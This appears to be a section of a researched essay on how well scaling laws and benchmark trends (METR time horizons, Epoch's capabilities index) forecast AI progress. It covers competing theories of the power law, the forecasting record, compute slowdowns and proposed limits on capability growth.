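People use models for the tasks they can do, which loss measures only indirectly. In a 2024 essay, *AI Scaling Myths*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, which matters little to users, and that no comparable regularity governs the appearance of new abilities. Models have gained many abilities since, but the essay's point was that the loss curve alone gave no grounds for expecting them. More recently, in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan has emphasized the gap between a capable model and a useful product, which tests of the model do not measure.

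*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, to check how often loss predicts task scores. On 18 tasks (39 per cent), scores improved smoothly enough to lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

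The 39 per cent depends on how the models were tested and what counted as a failure. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with a second study and found different trends on three. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. On a reading test, the second study showed no trend only because its models had such similar losses. Sudden jumps also counted as failures, although a forecaster using the right kind of curve might have predicted them.

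Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, disputed the pessimistic conclusion. They ran 130 experiments with up to 17 billion parameters and skipped loss altogether, assuming that

−ln Q = A/C^α

Here Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted so that guessing scores zero, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, fitted the curve to smaller runs and predicted larger ones on twelve benchmarks. The average error was 2 percentage points, rising to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the largest run used only 6.7 times more compute than the runs in the fit, and the best forecasts of loss extrapolate much further. They also excluded scores within 5 points of guessing from the fit, so the method needs models that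 can already do some of the task.

In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues published a way around that limit in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They gave models part of a worked solution, so that even weak ones solved some problems. Scores rose smoothly with the size of both the hint and the model. The researchers fitted one curve to both and used it to predict the score of a larger model with no hint. Across several model families and three hard benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, against 21 for ordinary curves. A version of the method predicted the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score of 25.9 per cent to within 3 points, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models missed by 13 points. The comparison covers only cases where some models in a family scored zero and others did not, which is where ordinary curves do worst. But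 it shows that some of the unpredictability came from the tests rather than the models.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether the training text changes. Drawing on earlier work, Lourie and colleagues concluded that models with equal loss have similar abilities as long as they train on the same data, even if their sizes and designs differ. Their own two designs fitted this pattern on a few easy tasks. Changing the data breaks this link between loss and ability, and so does further training after the main run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such training can shift task scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. Developers regularly change both the data and the later training. A task curve fitted to one generation of models is therefore like Koopmans's surface pattern, because it lasts only if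 several things stay the same together.

### Two proposed causes

An explanation would help most if developers could use it to work out which changes matter and when the curve should bend. As late as October 2025, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* described the reason for the power law as unclear. Two recent theories address different terms of the formula.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains the size term. A model represents each feature of text, such as "this word is a surname", as a direction in a space whose number of dimensions, m, is the network's width. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions must overlap, and each feature interferes with others. This is called superposition. For many directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference and, in their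 account, the loss it causes. Pearce and Song note that the number of parameters, N, grows roughly as the cube of the width when a network keeps its proportions. The size term should then fall as N^(−1/3), which is close to the fitted exponent of 0.348. Liu and colleagues also found that four families of open models matched their predictions.

If a model instead stores only the most common features, without overlap, its loss comes from the features it omits. Suppose the kth most common feature has a frequency proportional to k^−1.5. If the model stores the first m features, the total frequency of the rest falls as m^−0.5. Text with a different distribution of features would give a different exponent. When a model stores many heavily overlapping features, the exponent depends much less on the text, which may be why researchers keep finding similar curves.

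The mechanism also implies that the fitted curve should fail as the width approaches the number of features. If n features are spread as evenly as geometry allows in a network of width m, their average squared overlap is (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). For 100,000 features, this is almost exactly 1/m at a width of 1,000, half of 1/m at 50,000, and zero at 100,000. The loss should therefore start to fall faster than the curve, and a forecaster who relied on the curve would be too pessimistic. Predicting when this will happen would require counting the features of language. Width also does not fully determine the loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared a network of 6 layers and width 4,288 with one of 48 layers and width 1,600, which has about as many parameters. If only width mattered, the first should have had a loss roughly 8 per cent lower, but the two were within 3 per cent of each other.

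*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains the data term using two measurable properties of text. Tokens are less correlated the further apart they are, and the next token is easier to predict when more of the preceding text is known. A simplified calculation shows how these properties could determine an exponent. Suppose correlation falls as 1/distance. Random error in estimating it from D tokens falls as 1/√D, so a model can detect correlations out to a distance proportional to √D. If the remaining uncertainty falls as 1/√distance, the extra loss falls as D^(−1/4). With 16 times as much text, the model can use context four times as long, and the extra loss halves.

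The theory itself takes both rates of decline from the text, with nothing adjusted to fit the training runs. Its predictions closely matched experiments with two kinds of language model on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. This is closer to what Koopmans wanted, because a developer who plans to switch to another kind of text could measure its statistics first and forecast the new exponent. The theory also suggests that the trend should stop once the useful distance exceeds the length of the documents or the amount of text the model can take in at once, because more data can then no longer help by extending that distance. But the theory covers only cases where data is the limiting factor, and two small collections are a narrow test for models that train on trillions of tokens.

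Predicting a power law gives neither theory much support, since many unrelated processes produce one. Koopmans illustrated the same problem with a prankster whose false demand and supply equations fitted every observation. Experiments can distinguish each theory from its rivals by changing what it treats as the cause, such as the width of the network or the range of correlations in the text, and checking whether the exponent changes as predicted.

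### Thermodynamics before statistical mechanics

Kaplan and colleagues compared their results to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to its individual molecules. They hoped that someone would find "a 'statistical mechanics' underlying the 'thermodynamics' we have observed", meaning a theory of the parts from which the laws of the whole follow. (Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, have since tried to derive quantities such as temperature and entropy for the training process.)

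Vining would have approved of measuring the whole first, but he doubted that anyone could deduce its behaviour from that of its parts. Kaplan and colleagues hoped for such a deduction, so on this point they were closer to Koopmans. The history of the gas law partly supports both sides. Experimenters used the law long before they had a convincing theory of molecules, but that theory was needed to explain why the law fails at high pressure, where the molecules' size and mutual attraction matter.

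A smooth overall trend can also hide uneven parts. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a steady fall in loss may conceal abrupt changes in what models can do, just as steady growth of the whole economy does not show which technologies are behind it. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) reports training 255 models and fitting curves that compare, for example, regional varieties of English. The curves separate the varieties on which models merely start behind from those on which they improve more slowly. If the rates differ, a developer who knows only the overall loss cannot tell whether the next model will narrow or widen the gap between two groups of users.

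## Benchmark trends: how well they forecast, and what changed conditions do to them

Developers choose the models they use to fit a scaling law, but forecasters who plot models' abilities against release dates have no such control. Like Koopmans's economists, they have to work with data in which several causes changed at once, since compute, data and research staff all grew over the same years while training methods improved.

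### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and for most tasks it takes an average of the successful times as the task's length. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which amounts to

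chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model should complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones. The horizon measures difficulty, not the model's working time, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

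METR then plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date. From 2019 to 2025 the points lay close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months.

By early 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the tests to measure well, even though METR (2026) had just enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. In March METR gave a corrected horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66. An estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview followed in May. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives it as at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55, and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. The top of that range is 6.5 times the bottom, which equals about 19 months of progress if horizons double every seven months. METR now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and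 colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The slope of the trend is more certain than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope, whereas one that affects recent models more than earlier ones does change the slope. In March, for example, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier ones by less.

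### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so no single one covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind Epoch AI's index, which joins many benchmarks into one scale:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, GPT-4o would score 39 per cent and GPT-5 would score 79 per cent. Two models that took different benchmarks can still be compared if other models took both benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

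The scores cannot determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of one benchmark at 0 and its α at 1. On the resulting scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 0.67. (The published index uses the same method with different units.)

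Koopmans compared the reference cycle to Spearman's single factor of mental ability. The comparison fits Epoch's index even better, because the index is an estimate of one ability from many test scores. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe a model, but they found that it predicts scores well on most benchmarks with plenty of data. Among the exceptions, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, which may mean that developers concentrate on different abilities. A model's place on the index therefore depends partly on which benchmarks Epoch includes, and Koopmans would have asked what theory justified that choice.

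### Do the scales have units?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does, so claims that progress is exponential, or that a new model is a big leap, have no clear meaning. A ten-point gain on a benchmark might reflect a small improvement or an enormous one.

Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its score on the capability index, so each added unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40. The same models over the same years therefore show steady progress on the index and exponential progress on METR's graph. Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes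 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The objection does not apply to some claims. A forecaster needs no scale to say that one model is better than another, or that some model will complete a particular task by 2028. Money and compute have real units, so it makes sense to say that the money or compute needed to reach a given score has halved. A doubling time is also meaningful as a statement about METR's tasks. The objection is strongest against claims that AI in general is speeding up or slowing down.

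Such changes are hard to establish even on a fixed scale. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their scale was nearly twice as fast from April 2024. But when they ran their method on artificial data with no acceleration, they still found one 38 per cent of the time on average.

### The forecasting record

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to *Against the METR graph* in the AI news outlet Transformer. The case for extrapolation is that the trend has already continued through large changes in how developers build models. When one method began to give smaller gains, another took over, and forecasters did not need to predict which one. Koopmans thought it a great risk to rely on many causes all holding steady, but this trend lasted even though its causes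 changed.

In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a curve that levels off fits METR's data as well as an exponential does. They first fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025 and flattened after that. METR had rejected such curves because their early part looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

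Much of the disagreement comes from how the two fits measure error. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 per cent error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a 10 per cent error on a 150-minute horizon counts 225 times as much as a 100 per cent error on a one-minute horizon. As a result, the newest few models largely determine their curve.

Their second model is closer to what Koopmans wanted, because it includes a proposed cause. It multiplies an AI model's basic ability by a gain from reasoning, which is training to work through a problem step by step before answering. Each part follows its own S-curve. By their estimate, basic ability grew fastest in November 2024, and the gain from reasoning would grow fastest in June 2026. The combined forecast matches METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, assuming no new breakthrough.

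Later models don't fit the simple S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, which came out on either side of June 2025. The ceiling should be about twice these horizons, between three and four hours, but even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours.

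The second model is harder to test, since it agrees with METR's until July, and by then METR's suite could no longer measure the best models. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities but judged the advance roughly on trend. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, so the plateau has not appeared on those tasks. The theory is difficult to refute because Ge and colleagues offered their model as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and they could attribute continued growth to a new breakthrough. Their model has no separate measurements of basic ability and reasoning, only release dates and a note of which models reason, so it explains less than its two named causes suggest.

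Other forecasts allow a rough comparison between trends and judgement. Ho and colleagues found that their method, applied in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models arrived. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisited a forecast made that January. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Cotra, who works at METR, thought progress might have sped up and chose 24. By March, Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours and Cotra's guess had risen to more than 100, which suggested that the January adjustment was in the right direction but much too small.

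In 2025, reasoning about causes led forecasters to overestimate progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August, but GPT-5 managed 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. Continuing the 2024 pace from January would have given a forecast about a quarter too low for August, while 8 hours was 3.5 times GPT-5's actual horizon. AI 2027 also forecast faster progress than occurred. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that it forecast a score of 85 per cent on a coding benchmark by the end of that August, when the best score was 75 per cent.

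These are single forecasts that people chose to revisit, and they cover fewer variables than Christ's test of his economic model. The results are still similar to his. The naive forecasts were wrong, usually because they were too cautious, but nobody had a causal account that reliably did better.

### Tasks outside the trend

A benchmark on which every model scores zero adds nothing to a trend. Ho and colleagues note that their newest benchmarks have few good scores, which makes the estimates of their difficulty very uncertain and probably too high. Extrapolation relies on tasks that models can already partly do, so it gives little warning of abilities that haven't appeared yet.

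Ordinary work contains many such tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of employees. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

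Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from the index with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR already expected horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so this gap does not show that METR's trend is wrong for the tasks it measures. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, the benchmark trend will be a poor guide to how fast horizons grow on real work, as well as to how long they are.

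### If compute growth slows

So far the forecasts have assumed that conditions continue much as before. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that horizons have doubled every 7 months while compute grew fourfold a year, and that compute growth now falls to twofold. Let g be the number of times the horizon doubles in a year and c the number of times compute doubles. Two possible equations are

compute drives all progress: g = 0.857c

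compute drives half of it: g = 0.857 + 0.429c

Fourfold growth means that c is 2, and both equations then give 1.714 doublings a year, or one every 7 months. When c falls to 1, the horizon doubles every 14 months under the first equation and every 9.3 months under the second. After three years it is 6 times as long under the first and 14 times under the second, but a forecaster who extends the old trend expects it to be 35 times as long. Koopmans's identification problem arises here because no amount of data from the years of fourfold growth can show which equation is right.

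Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue for the first equation. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and ideas may get harder to find. Eventually, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

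In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, models are projected to reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, the projected delay is seven years.

The evidence supports only part of the model. Whitfill and colleagues compared smaller and larger members of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though somewhat more slowly for the largest models. But the models within each family used the same algorithms, so the comparison cannot show whether better algorithms depend on compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that they do, and the forecast of long delays depends on that assumption. In an appendix, they add researchers' labour as a second source of better algorithms. If algorithms account for half of progress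 and depend almost entirely on labour, and labour keeps growing at its old rate, their model gives nearly the 9.3 months of the second equation.

Ho and colleagues tried to measure the contribution of algorithms directly. They estimated that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 of the total 0.55 units a year. But their range was 0.1 to 0.5, or from a fifth to nine-tenths of all progress. A laboratory that lost access to chips for reasons unrelated to its research would provide better evidence, much as a wet season helps to identify the demand for a crop. This evidence would still be imperfect, because the laboratory could copy its rivals' algorithms.

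AI may also be supplying some of the labour. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If so, research effort could grow faster even as compute slows, and neither equation would hold. The cause of an apparent speed-up can be hard to determine. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that the points fit a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The jump could come from a larger model and the steeper slope from AI's help with research, but the graph alone isn't enough to confirm either.

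### Limits on capability growth

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Suppose a regulator restricted compute so that horizons doubled no more than once every 14 months. Under the first equation, halving compute growth would be enough, but under the second, compute would have to stop growing altogether. If the regulator only halved compute growth and the second equation was true, horizons would double every 9.3 months. We can't tell from the historical trend which equation is true, and no government has tried such a limit, so Koopmans's warning about policy is strongest in cases like this.

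The regulator could avoid the question of causes by testing each new model and blocking those that had advanced too far, but that requires a precise measure. With uncertainty as large as that in the Mythos Preview figure, the regulator could not tell a model that was on schedule from one that was a year ahead.

Lucas's critique also applies to benchmarks, because developers may change what they do once a rule or a prize depends on one. Suppose a laboratory can lengthen its models' horizons by improving their general ability or by giving them practice on tasks like METR's. If it has given them no practice, the horizon tracks general ability exactly. Suppose investors then begin to reward long horizons, and the laboratory gains one doubling from each source. The measured horizon quadruples, but general ability only doubles. A legal limit on horizons would instead give the laboratory reason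 to work on abilities that the test leaves out, so slow growth on the benchmark could conceal faster growth elsewhere.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that a model can raise its horizon by getting a few long tasks right through luck or overfitting to the test. METR keeps its tasks private and checks suspicious runs for cheating. This makes it harder to train on the tasks themselves, but developers can still focus on similar ones. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, as it can for most of METR's original tasks. Part of the trend may therefore reflect where developers have focused their training.

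The weak results on judgement and office work are consistent with this, but they would also occur if the benchmarks had never measured those abilities. New tasks are a better test, because a model that had only practised for the old suite should do badly on them. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities still improved exponentially. This suggests that the gains don't come only from practice for one test, at least in work that a program can check.
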